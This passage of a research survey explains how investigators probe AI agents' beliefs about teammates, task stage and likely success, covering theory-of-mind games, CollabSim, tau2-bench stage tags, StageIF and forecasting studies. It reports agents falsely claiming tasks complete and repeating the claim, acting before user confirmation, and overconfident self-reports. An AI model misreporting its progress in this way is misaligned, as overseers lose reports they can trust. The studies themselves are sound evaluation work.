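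Investigators can also make the copy after the run. If they saved the full text that the model read, they can rebuild any moment and ask new questions about it. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) used saved logs this way to question agents from a group chat again in different words. The original question asked for an answer based on the agent's knowledge and the discussion. When the researchers asked the agents that had answered falsely what they themselves believed, 86.4% still gave a false answer and 9.1% gave a true one. If the researchers had only asked a single question during the run and left it there, they couldn't have repeated the same moment to check the wording.

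*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) questions an agent without requiring the model to write a reply. It adds a yes-or-no question, such as whether the key is in the box, to the agent's history and compares the scores the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word.

However, a fork doesn't show whether the agent had an answer before it was asked. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, had language models choose a secret word for another player to guess letter by letter. After four turns they copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. The five candidates were the revealed word and four others that also fitted the letters so far. A model passed if it said yes to the revealed word and no to the other four.

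Four ordinary chat models passed in 2 to 12% of games. Some said yes to several words, and others denied the word they had just revealed in another copy. The chat software had discarded the models' private reasoning after each turn. Nothing left in the conversation determined the secret word, so each copy had to make up an answer. When the researchers kept the private reasoning between turns, the same models passed in 82 to 98% of games.

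A map of a program, unlike a secret word, is based on facts in files that the agent has read. Several copies of the agent could draw the same correct map even if the original had never put those facts together, so their agreement doesn't show that the original was using the map. A copy's map shows what the agent could work out from its context at that moment. For example, a copy might correctly report that one file must not import another, a rule it worked out only because it was asked, while the original run continues without it.

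## Agent teams asked what their teammates know

A coding agent can check its map of the code against the files, but an agent in a team also has to keep track of what its teammates have seen and heard, which no file contains. Crediting subgoals to individual agents shows who completed them, but not whether one agent knew what another had found.

Psychologists call the ability to reason about what others know, believe and want *theory of mind*. In one test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves the marble to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Researchers have given written versions of this test to language models, with disputed results. Ma, Sansom and colleagues (2023) warned in *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* that models may have been trained on the test stories or may rely on shortcuts. Only three of the benchmarks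 they reviewed had the model act in an environment alongside others. Li, Chong and colleagues (2023) asked agents theory-of-mind questions during a shared task in *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*.

### Three agents, five rooms and five bombs

The agents, called Alpha, Bravo and Charlie, search five rooms for five bombs. They defuse a bomb by applying coloured wire cutters in the right order, which they learn by inspecting the bomb. Two of the bombs need one cut, two need two, and one needs three. Each cut is worth 10 points once the bomb is defused, so the maximum score is 90. Each agent carries only two of the three colours, so a bomb that needs all three takes at least two agents.

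In each round, an agent can move to an adjoining room, inspect a bomb or use a cutter, and can also send its teammates a message. The game shows each agent where its teammates are, but the agent learns what they did only if they report it. A run ends after 30 rounds if the team hasn't finished.

After every action, the researchers asked about the consequences. Suppose Alpha has just inspected Bomb 3 while Charlie is in another room:

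| Kind of question | Question to Alpha | Right answer before Alpha tells anyone | Right answer after Charlie reads Alpha's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | Do you know the sequence of Bomb 3? | Yes | Yes |
| First-order belief: what a teammate knows | Does Charlie know the sequence of Bomb 3? | No | Yes |
| Second-order belief: what a teammate thinks the agent knows | Is Charlie aware that you know the sequence of Bomb 3? | No | Yes |

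### An answer key written by people

The game recorded where Charlie was and which messages it received, but not what it knew, so human annotators read the full record of the run and judged each answer. They considered whether the teammate was in the room and saw what happened, whether it had been there before, and whether anyone had told it. They discussed unclear cases to apply the same standard to every team.

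These criteria establish that a teammate had the chance to know something. Li and colleagues call the resulting answer key an approximation because it assumes that agents process information as a rational person would. One reason to doubt this assumption is that the agents could see only the rules and the last two rounds of their history. Suppose Bravo reports a bomb's sequence in round 3, and in round 10 the researchers ask Alpha whether Charlie knows it. Under the annotators' criteria, the right answer is "yes". But the message is no longer in Charlie's context, so unless Charlie wrote the sequence down, it can't know it. Alpha would then lose credit for correctly answering "no".

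For agents that keep written notes, the researchers suggest comparing Alpha's answer with Charlie's notes instead. The answer key would then depend on what Charlie had recorded, even if the notes were wrong.

### Equal scores and different answers

Each agent in one GPT-4 team kept such notes in a written *belief state*, which listed the bombs, the connections between rooms, each teammate's location and tools, and the available actions. The notes stayed in the context, like the maps that Sapunov's coding agents kept. Another GPT-4 team and a team using the older ChatGPT model had no notes. The last three columns give the share of questions that each team answered correctly.

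| Team | Score | Rounds | Valid actions | Own knowledge | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 43 | 30.0 | 62.5% | 79.0% | 41.9% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 28.3 | 71.8% | 80.0% | 60.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 with belief state | 90 | 12.3 | 86.1% | 97.2% | 80.1% | 69.4% |

Both GPT-4 teams defused every bomb and so got the same score, but their answers differed by 17 points on questions about their own knowledge and 20 points on questions about their teammates' knowledge. However, one team finished in fewer than half as many rounds as the other, which was enough to tell that it worked better without asking any questions. Its round count was close to the 11 needed by a team trained specifically for this game.

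The questions add some indication of where the two teams differed. The belief state helped least with second-order questions, where the gain was only five points. It recorded where each teammate was, which helps in working out what that teammate has seen, but it didn't record who had told whom what. For questions about its own knowledge, an agent could look up the answer in the belief state. If asked whether it knew the sequence of Bomb 1, for example, it could read the line for Bomb 1. The 97.2% therefore shows that the agents kept good notes and read them, not that they remembered the information.

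The notes repeated which rooms were connected and which actions were allowed, so they may also have saved time for reasons unrelated to what agents knew about their teammates. If each agent acted once per round, the team without notes made about 85 attempts per run, 24 of them invalid, and the team with notes made 37, five of them invalid. Fewer invalid attempts account for 19 of the 48 attempts saved. The other 29 were valid actions that the team with notes didn't need, perhaps including returns to rooms a teammate had already searched.

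ChatGPT showed the reverse pattern. It answered questions about its own knowledge as well as GPT-4 did without notes, but scored only 43, barely more than the 38 scored by agents acting at random. The two models differed much more on questions about teammates. The ChatGPT team may have failed because its members misjudged one another, but a model that plans badly might also do poorly on both the task and the harder questions without one causing the other. ChatGPT got only 11.6% of the second-order questions right. Guessing on yes-or-no questions would get about half right, so it was probably repeating the same mistake.

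Li and colleagues ran three trials per team. That makes luck an unlikely explanation for a gap as large as 12 rounds against 28, at least in this one small game, but it is too few to interpret a five-point difference on second-order questions. Each run produced many answers, but they weren't independent, because one missed message can spoil several in a row. The teams also got different questions, because each question depended on what an agent had just done, and the slower team got more than twice as many. Both models date from early 2023, so their percentages are weak evidence about current models.

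### The room that Alpha never reached

The questions were hardest when an agent had misinformed its teammates. In one case, Alpha announced that it was moving to Room 8, which it couldn't reach. After the move failed, the researchers asked Alpha whether Charlie was aware that Alpha knew the contents of Room 8.

The question has a false premise, because Alpha doesn't know the contents. According to the annotated answer, Charlie, having read the announcement, might assume that Alpha knows. But the game also shows Charlie where Alpha is, so Charlie should be able to work out that Alpha never arrived. In the last sentence of the answer, the annotator mistakenly wrote "Room 5" instead of Room 8.

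The GPT-4 agent with a belief state replied that Charlie was not explicitly aware of its knowledge, but might assume that it would eventually learn what was in the room. This answer is hard to mark. "Not aware" is defensible, since Alpha had no knowledge of the room for Charlie to be aware of. But the explanation overlooks the failed move, so the agent may have reached an acceptable answer from a false belief about where it was. Three simpler questions would separate the possibilities: whether Alpha knows what is in Room 8, where Charlie thinks Alpha is, and whether Charlie thinks Alpha has seen Room 8. A wrong answer to the first would show that the problem was Alpha's belief about its own position, not its reasoning about Charlie.

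### Four classic experiments with agents as participants

Annotating answers like these is slow, and it becomes impractical when researchers ask several questions after every action in dozens of runs. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CollabSim*, published in June, use measures that need no annotators. Their software puts agents through four experiments that researchers designed for human teams:

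| Experiment | What the agents do | Outcome | One measure of the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape Factory | Produce and trade shapes to fill orders | Money | Share of trade offers accepted |
| DayTrader | Invest privately or in a shared pool | Money | Share of investments made in the pool |
| Hidden Profile | Combine scattered facts to choose the best candidate | Share of correct votes | Share of messages that pass on private facts about the best candidate |
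| Map Task | One describes a route and the other draws it | Accuracy of the drawn route | Progress along the route per message |

The researchers tested Llama-4, Qwen3.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. They ran each model both with a short persona alone and with added instructions based on teamwork research, such as confirming that a message has been understood before moving on. They also varied team size, how much agents could write, and how much of each other's work they could see.

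After every action, the software asks the agent about the state of the task, what its teammates are trying to do, and its own reasoning. In DayTrader, for example, the last question is "At this moment, what do you plan to do?" Nobody marks the replies as right or wrong. The researchers derive two numbers from them instead. One is the agent's confidence in its understanding, which it reports itself on a scale that runs up to 1. The other is the similarity between different agents' replies. A language model called Sentence-BERT converts each reply into a list of numbers, *a* or *b*, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

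Similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Replies with much the same content should score close to 1.

### Confidence beside results

In several cases, teams with very different results reported almost the same confidence, or the worse team reported more:

| Team | Result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Map Task, Llama-4, very short messages | Route accuracy 0.04 | 0.99 |
| Map Task, GPT-5.5, drawing visible to the guide | Route accuracy 0.98 | 0.94 |
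| Hidden Profile, Llama-4 | 0% of votes correct | 0.94 |
| Hidden Profile, GPT-5.5 | 100% of votes correct | 0.93 |
| Shape Factory, ten Llama-4 agents with teamwork instructions | No orders completed | 0.98 |
| Shape Factory, six GPT-5.5 agents | A third of agents completed their orders | 0.92 |

The ten Llama-4 agents accepted no trades and ended with an average of $200, the amount they had started with. Yet their confidence was the highest in any version of that experiment.

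Across Hidden Profile's 16 combinations of model, instructions and message length, teams that failed were almost as confident as teams that succeeded. Confidence averaged 0.90 in the ten combinations where nobody voted for the right candidate and 0.93 in the five where most or all votes were right. The gap comes from Claude, whose four teams all failed and were less confident than the others. Without Claude, the teams with no correct votes averaged 0.94.

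DayTrader with nine agents shows that confidence can change independently of behaviour. The teamwork instructions raised GPT-5.5's confidence from 0.80 to 0.91, but it still put almost nothing into the shared pool and earned about the same. The same instructions raised the share of Claude's investments that went into the pool from 0.8% to 64.3% and its average wealth from 3,252 to 15,005, while its confidence went from 0.85 to 0.86.

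The confidence score resembles pilots' self-ratings after a flight, which mostly don't match their answers to factual questions. Chen and colleagues call the score in the Map Task "situation awareness confidence", but an agent can report high confidence while being completely wrong about the map. Misplaced confidence can still help explain a failure. One Llama-4 guide told the follower to continue south to a "stone wall" without checking that the follower could identify it, whereas a less confident guide might have asked.

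The outcomes are uncertain too. Every percentage of correct votes in Hidden Profile is a multiple of a third, as a single session with three voters would produce. With short messages, GPT-5.5 fell from 100% to 0% when the researchers added the teamwork instructions, but this may just be variation between sessions.

### When good teammates should answer differently

The similarity scores have a different problem. Averaged over all teams, they were:

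| Question about | Map Task | Shape Factory | Hidden Profile | DayTrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the task | 0.840 | 0.881 | 0.912 | 0.893 |
| Teammates' intentions | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.856 | 0.889 |
| Own plan | 0.764 | 0.868 | 0.889 | 0.902 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that agents struggle most to align on their partners' intentions, where their answers had the lowest similarity in three of the four experiments. But each agent is asked about a different partner. In the Map Task, the guide should reply that its partner is trying to draw a route, and the follower should reply that its partner is trying to describe one. Their replies will differ even if both understand the situation perfectly. The same is true of their plans, so good teamwork would produce some of the low similarity in the Map Task.

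An older experiment with people, *MindCraft* (Bara, CH-Wang and Chai, 2021), avoided this by pairing the questions. Two players made materials together in Minecraft, and the game paused every 75 seconds for questions. While one player answered whether they had made blue wool, the other answered whether their partner had. Bara and colleagues counted matching answers as common ground. Players normally know what they have made, so a match usually means that the partner is right as well. Agreement about finished materials stayed at around 80% throughout, while agreement about what a partner was making at that moment rose from about 12% to over 60% by the end of the game.

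CollabSim already collects most of what such a comparison needs. Researchers could compare one agent's stated plan with its partner's reply about what that agent is trying to do. In teams of more than two, the question would have to name the teammate. Researchers could check answers about the state of the task, such as how many orders a teammate has filled, against the software's records.

Sentence-BERT may also rate two replies as similar when they share nearly all their words but have opposite meanings, as in "Candidate C copes well with stress" and "Candidate C does not cope well with stress". *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) cites a test on 20 sentence pairs in which Sentence-BERT and similar measures gave high similarity scores to sentences and their negations. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings*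 (2025) tested a range of later systems on a sentence, a paraphrase and a negated version, and most failed to rate the paraphrase as much closer than the negation to the original. Two agents could therefore count as closely aligned while disagreeing about the one fact that matters.

### How a team can agree and be wrong

Even a perfect measure of agreement wouldn't measure accuracy. Suppose two agents answer yes-or-no questions, each is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

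Agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

They agree on 82% of the questions whether each is right 90% of the time or only 10% of the time.

Language models' mistakes aren't independent, which makes agreement even less informative. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. If models picked among the wrong options at random, two that were both wrong would choose the same one a third of the time. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Agreement on errors was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Many teams run all their agents on the same model.

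Agents can also talk each other into a mistake. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), agents debated 1,963 questions on which they had at first disagreed, and 469 of those debates (23.9%) ended with everyone agreeing on a wrong answer. In one setting of *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), more positive relations between agents raised the share of such outcomes from 11.2% to 32.0%.

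Hidden Profile tasks make this kind of error likely because the facts that everyone knows favour the wrong choice. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give the example of four agents choosing where to evacuate people. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel leads to East Town, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The remaining two each know one of two facts that together imply that a truck is burning in the tunnel. North Hill, which also has a driveway, is the right choice, but only an agent that has heard the others' facts can see why. If an investigator asked all four at the start whether the bridge was a good way out, they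 might well agree that it was.

Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, single agents given all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time, while teams that had to share the facts with each other chose correctly 30.1% of the time. The agents could use the facts once they had them. On 18 of the tasks, teams running on GPT-4.1 were right 3.7% of the time after ordinary discussion and 92.6% of the time when each agent had to reveal everything it knew in the first round.

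Questioning agents privately could catch some of these failures. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) describes teams that reach a wrong consensus because agents who disagree stay silent. The conversation looks unanimous, but an investigator who asked each agent separately might find the dissent. If every agent has come to believe the wrong answer, they will all give the same answer in private, and the investigator needs an answer key to find the mistake.

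In DayTrader, agents can read one another correctly and agree on a strategy but still do badly as a team. A private investment doubles, while money in the shared pool triples and is then split equally among everyone. Suppose three agents have $60 each. If all invest privately, each gets $120, and if all use the pool, each gets $180. But if two use the pool and the third invests privately, the third gets $240 and the others get $120. Chen and colleagues found that agents' replies became more similar as DayTrader groups grew. Judging by the logs, this was because the agents had converged on investing privately to avoid being exploited. They had read one another correctly, but they all ended up with less money than if they had all used the pool.

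Researchers who study human teams measure similarity and accuracy separately. In *Team mental models and team performance*, Lim and Klein (2006) had soldiers in 71 combat teams rate how closely pairs of statements about their work were related. They measured similarity by comparing the ratings within each team, and accuracy by comparing them with the ratings of three army captains. For ideas about tasks and equipment, similarity correlated with performance three weeks later at 0.29, and accuracy at 0.42. The two measures also correlated with each other at 0.57, partly because members who are all accurate must also agree. In *Team Composition, Cognition, and Effectiveness*, Resick, Mitchelson and colleagues (2010) studied 67 teams in a simulated search task and found that accuracy was related to achieving the goal but similarity wasn't.

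### Marking a team's shared picture

Researchers can measure accuracy in agent teams if they build the situation themselves. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) start from a complete and reliable description of a patient or a disaster, divide it among several agents, and add plausible false information. The team has to answer a multiple-choice question and reconstruct the full situation. A language model then checks the reconstruction fact by fact against the original description, and the team gets credit for keeping true facts and leaving out false ones. On a sample, the model's judgments agreed with those of human annotators 86% of the time.

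Across seven models and three settings, teams averaged 64.7% on the question and 43.1% on the reconstruction. In one of the medical settings, GPT-5 scored 86.2% on the question and 33.2% on the reconstruction. The two scores can differ because, for example, a team asked only about the north side of a disaster area can answer correctly while being wrong about the east side.

A low reconstruction score doesn't necessarily mean that a team believed something false, because teams also lose credit for leaving out true facts. These omissions were a large part of the problem. When the researchers divided the facts among agents without adding false information, reconstruction scores were still about 34% lower than with complete information, while scores on the question were only 7 to 12% lower.

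The false beliefs that remained affected later plans. Wan and colleagues asked for broader clinical plans based on reconstructions that still contained errors, and 43% of those plans were inconsistent with the plans that followed from the correct description.

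## Agents asked how far they have got and whether they will succeed

An agent that works alone can still misjudge its own task. It may judge that it has finished when it hasn't, or predict that it will succeed at something it can't do. Software often relies on these judgments. Wang and colleagues examined 17 widely used frameworks for building agents. In 13 of them, whether the run continues normally depends on a signal from the model, such as a completion marker in the text or a reply that doesn't call a tool.

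### Four stages of a customer-service call

To find out whether such signals are reliable, Wang and colleagues added one rule to the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench. Every message to the customer must end with one of four tags. The examples here come from an invented call about slow mobile data:

| Tag | When the agent should use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NEEDS_INFO | It is still gathering information | It asks where the customer is |
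| READY | It is about to act and nothing has changed yet | It offers to switch on data roaming |
| POST_OBS | Something has changed but the task isn't done | Roaming is on, but the speed is still too low |
| COMPLETED | Nothing remains to be done | The speed meets the requirement |

The answer key comes from a replay of the conversation, made before anyone looks at the agent's tag. A task counts as complete when the benchmark's own conditions for success hold. In 20 of the 114 telecom tasks, the agent must also have transferred the customer to a human. An earlier answer key left out the transfer and counted those tasks as complete from the first message, until an audit found the mistake.

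Of the 11 models that went through all the telecom tasks, seven tagged at least 93% of their messages and four tagged about 10% or fewer. An investigator can't tell from missing tags what those four took the stage to be. Among the models that did report, the weak point differed. These are the shares of correct tags for four successive OpenAI models and one from Google:

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
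|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

The researchers corrected the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra because both models wrapped replies in JSON, a format for structured data, and the program that reads the tags rejected those replies. GPT-6 Astra did this in every reply, so it scored 0% at every stage until the researchers removed the wrapper. GPT-5.6 Sol did it in about a third of its replies. Software that expected a bare tag could not have used these replies, but the model had nearly always named the right stage until the task was complete.

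### Wrong tags and unclear labels

For the models that did worst mid-task, 82 to 90% of the wrong tags named a stage the task had already left. The others reported completion too early. In 67% of GPT-5.5's runs with at least two mid-task messages, every one of those messages had the wrong tag.

These models seem to have failed to notice that anything had changed, but they may instead have tagged what they were doing at that moment. Suppose two faults prevent a customer from sending picture messages, and the agent fixes the first and then asks a question to diagnose the second. The correct tag is POST_OBS, because something has changed. But the agent is also still gathering information, which is how its instructions define NEEDS_INFO. An agent that tagged its current activity would be wrong after every repair except the last.

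The errors were concentrated where this reading would lead us to expect them. In picture-message tasks, which involve several faults, the three weakest models got every mid-task tag wrong in 108 of 142 runs, compared with 24 of 59 in tasks about restoring phone service. But tasks with several faults are also harder to keep track of, which could also explain the pattern. Wang and colleagues warn that the wrong tags don't show that a model was slow to update its understanding of the task. Asking a plainer question, such as whether anything has changed on the customer's phone since the call began, would come closer to testing that.

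GPT-6 Astra's errors at the end of tasks have a similar explanation. It seems to have been reporting whether the customer's problem was solved. Transferring a customer to a human ends the agent's job without solving the problem, and GPT-6 Astra never used COMPLETED after a transfer, in 18 opportunities. It also never used it in 42 other messages sent before the customer had written something like "it works now". All 65 of its correct completion tags were among the remaining 75 messages. In telecom tasks the customer changes some settings on their own phone, so the agent can't know the problem is solved until the customer reports it. The researchers identified customers' confirmations by searching for keywords, and they don't claim to have shown why the model didn't use the tag in these cases.

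### Scripted conversations that separate four failures

Some stages come up more often than others in real conversations, and the τ²-bench answer key can't be used to tell NEEDS_INFO from READY. Wang and colleagues therefore built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted conversations about scheduling and customer support. Each script stops at four points where the agent should give a report, one for each stage, and at a fifth where it should call a tool and report nothing. The researchers wrote all the turns leading up to each point, so a mistake at one can't affect the next.

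Suppose a user wants to move a meeting to Friday and then notify the participants. The agent has just moved the meeting. It should now tell the user and add the tag for unfinished work. It can fail in four ways:

| Failure | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Acting instead of reporting | Calls the tool that notifies the participants |
| Omitting the report | Writes that it will notify the participants next, without a tag |
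| Malforming the report | Writes the right tag but doesn't close it |
| Naming the wrong stage | Writes a correctly formed tag for a completed task |

The main score, adherence, is the share of points at which the agent replied and correctly reported the stage:

| Model | Waiting for the user | Ready to act | One step done | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.5% | 18.8% | 15.6% | 66.2% |
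| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81.9% | 5.8% | 14.0% | 75.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 62.5% | 4.2% | 6.7% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.7% | 58.2% | 34.5% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 83.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 21.7% | 1.2% | 2.9% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.2% | 0.8% | 4.6% | 54.6% |

Six of the seven models did better at the end than at the other three moments combined, by 29 to 89 points. This resembles the mid-task drop on τ²-bench, but different failures cause it. In a second batch of tests at the two middle moments, the models acted instead of reporting in 48.1% of cases, left out the report in 25.4% and formatted it incorrectly in 10.7%. They reported correctly in 11.4%, so they named the wrong stage in less than 5%.

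A second score leaves out the points where the agent called a tool:

Adherence = correct reports ÷ points where a report was due

Report validity = correct reports ÷ points where a report was due and the agent replied

With all versions of the prompt combined, Qwen3.5-122B's adherence was 28.6% before the end of the task and 61.3% at the end. Its report validity barely changed, at 59.5% and 61.3%, so its lower adherence before the end came almost entirely from calling tools. Qwen3.5-35B often replied to the user mid-task, but seldom with a correct report. Its report validity was 14.3% before the end and 97.7% at the end.

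### Telling a misunderstanding from a missing report

An agent that goes straight from moving the meeting to notifying the participants breaks the reporting rule, but it is doing what the user asked and may know exactly where the task stands. At the "ready to act" point, the instructions also require the user's confirmation, so acting there is a more serious mistake, though the agent may still have judged the stage correctly. Some of these tool calls are unrelated to the reporting rule. When Wang and colleagues removed the rule, two of nine models still called a tool at nearly half of the points before the end, although they did so even more often with the rule in place.

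Not knowing the current stage wasn't the main problem for agents in StageIF. The clearest evidence is a test in which the researchers wrote the true stage into the prompt, so that the agent only had to copy it. For the six models with a clear gap between results at the end and at earlier points, this could plausibly have closed no more than a sixth of the gap. A reminder placed just before the reply reduced omissions at the middle points from 25.4% to 16.6%, but the share of tool calls hardly changed and correct reports rose only from 11.4% to 14.0%. Letting models reason before they replied changed their mid-task adherence by between −12.5 and +7.5 points.

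The researchers also asked agents directly about the stage. Agents that had written a useful reply but forgotten the tag named the right stage 98.1% of the time, so a missing tag can hide a correct judgment. However, the right stage was NEEDS_INFO in every case, and an agent that always gave this answer would have scored 100%. A false claim of completion is more than a formatting error. When agents that had wrongly reported a task as complete were asked about the stage, all 820 answers repeated the claim, and deleting the earlier tag before asking again made almost no difference.

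Even a persistent false claim may depend on what the agent takes "completed" to mean. In one experiment, only the first of two steps was done. The researchers removed the tool for the second step and added a note that another system would handle it. This didn't change how much of the task was done, but false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. An agent might reasonably conclude that it had nothing left to do. In a follow-up, removing the tool without adding the note made models report more often, and the additional reports included both correct reports and false claims of completion.

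Questions about specific conditions avoid much of this ambiguity. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as agents in simulated homes. Before each action, the agent lists which of the task's requirements are currently met, and the researchers check this list against the simulator's records. If the task is to put a key on the table, for instance, the agent has to report whether the key is there. The researchers sometimes make an action fail or undo something the agent has achieved. The agent gets no error message, but it can usually tell from its next view of the room.

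The models often reported progress when an action had changed nothing, and often failed to notice when a requirement they had met no longer held. They overestimated their progress more as the run went on. The usual mid-task error on τ²-bench was the opposite, with models naming stages that were too early. The overestimates are harder to attribute to the wording of a label than that error is. An agent that assumes its actions worked will overestimate more and more, because it counts each unnoticed failure as progress.

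### When the report changes the task

Agents can also fail tasks because they leave out a report. Wang and colleagues ran a working version of their scenarios with eight models. Agents finished 40.8% of tasks when the software ended a run after any reply that had no tag or had a tag claiming completion. They finished 53.8% when the software ignored tags and handed control back to the user after any reply without a tool call. In the first setup, missing tags ended 22.7% of runs and premature claims of completion ended 1.6%. Only the first setup's prompts asked for tags, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole difference.

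Asking an agent to estimate its progress can make it perform worse. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had agents in WebShop, a simulated online shop, estimate their progress as a percentage before each action, and included the estimate in the prompt for that action. The success rate fell from 57.4% to 53.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 42.8% to 36.3% for GPT-5.1. In one run, the agent put its progress at 80% because it mistook an available colour for one it had already selected.

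Agents that received random percentages instead also did worse than agents that received none, so some of the harm may come from the extra text. But what the percentages are also matters. Success rose to 59.6% and 47.3% when the researchers first showed the model earlier runs with percentages it had assigned after learning how each run ended. With random percentages in those examples, success was 57.8% and 45.3%. Asking a copy of the run would avoid these effects.

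### Calibration and discrimination

A forecast is harder to check than a progress report, because an agent that gives itself a 70% chance of success and fails may still have been right about the chance. Researchers therefore compare many forecasts with their outcomes and look for two properties. Forecasts are *calibrated* if they match how often the agent succeeds, so that it completes about 70% of the tasks it gives a 70% chance. They *discriminate* if they are higher for tasks the agent completes than for tasks it fails.

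Suppose three agents each attempt the same five tasks and all succeed at the first two:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 (success) | 40% | 95% | 90% |
| Task 2 (success) | 40% | 90% | 60% |
| Task 3 (failure) | 40% | 85% | 70% |
| Task 4 (failure) | 40% | 80% | 20% |
| Task 5 (failure) | 40% | 75% | 10% |
| Average forecast | 40% | 85% | 50% |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 45 points | 10 points |
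| AUROC | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Overconfidence is the average forecast minus the success rate, which is 40% here. AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, comes from comparing every success with every failure:

AUROC = (pairs in which the success has the higher forecast + half of the ties) ÷ all pairs

Two successes and three failures make six pairs of one success and one failure. Agent C ranks five of them correctly, so it scores 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83. Guessing at random would average 0.5.

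Agent A is perfectly calibrated overall, but its forecasts don't help anyone decide which tasks to give it. Agent B is badly overconfident, but a manager who had noticed the pattern could trust its forecasts of 90% or more and check the rest. An overconfident agent that discriminates well is easier to fix than a calibrated one that doesn't, because subtracting a constant from every forecast changes the calibration without changing the ranking.

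### Before, during and after a coding task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts on 100 difficult software-repair tasks. A second agent, running on the same model as the one doing the repair, made the forecasts so that the questions couldn't disturb the work. Before the repair, this second agent could read the task and the code. During the repair, it saw the first quarter, half or three quarters of the record of the run. Afterwards, it saw the finished change to the code, called a patch, but couldn't run any tests. In a variant of this last condition, it was told to look for bugs before forecasting.

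Each cell shows the average forecast, with the AUROC in brackets:

| Moment of asking | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters of the way | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
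| After the repair | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After the repair, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

The forecasts were too high at almost every point. Before the repair, Gemini 3 Pro gave nearly every task about a 99% chance of success, so its forecasts barely distinguished harder tasks from easier ones. After the repair, it predicted success 77% of the time and had succeeded 22% of the time.

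For all three models, forecasts made before the repair were slightly better at separating successes from failures than those made afterwards, even though the second agent had less information beforehand. Plausible-looking patches may have misled it. In one task, involving a dark mode for a web browser, it first gave a 45% chance of success because the right setting would be hard to find without documentation. It raised this to 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed. The differences are small, though. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the plausible range for the true AUROC is 0.50 to 0.75 before the repair and 0.46 to 0.70 after it, so the study doesn't establish which moment is better.

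The forecasts made during the repair show that the second agent's calibration can improve without it getting better at telling which runs will succeed. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% to 37% by the halfway point, much closer to the actual success rate of 27%. But it fell slightly more for successful runs than for failing ones, and the AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. By three quarters of the way, the model was underconfident, which Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet".

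Of the forecasts made before or after the repair, those made while looking for bugs were the least overconfident, but the reason differed between models. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its forecasts by about the same amount for good and bad patches. A simple statistical correction of its ordinary forecasts would have calibrated them much better. The other two models lowered their forecasts more for patches that failed, which suggests that they had found real faults, though with so few successes this could be chance. One of the failed patches was a one-line fix for a library catalogue. An ordinary review gave it an 85% chance of success, while the review that looked for bugs found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave it 25%.

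Newer models have since replaced all three, but every model tested in *Blind Spots* (2026) was also overconfident. The models read descriptions of command-line tasks and estimated their chances of success before taking any action. On one set of tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set, the models' success rates fell by more than their forecasts did, so the two gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

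### When a forecast starts to mean something

On long research tasks, the confidence agents state at the end predicts success much better than it did for code. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models answer hard questions by searching the web and state their confidence at every step. The AUROC of that confidence averaged 0.85 at the end, but it was no more than 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 when 90% of the task was done.

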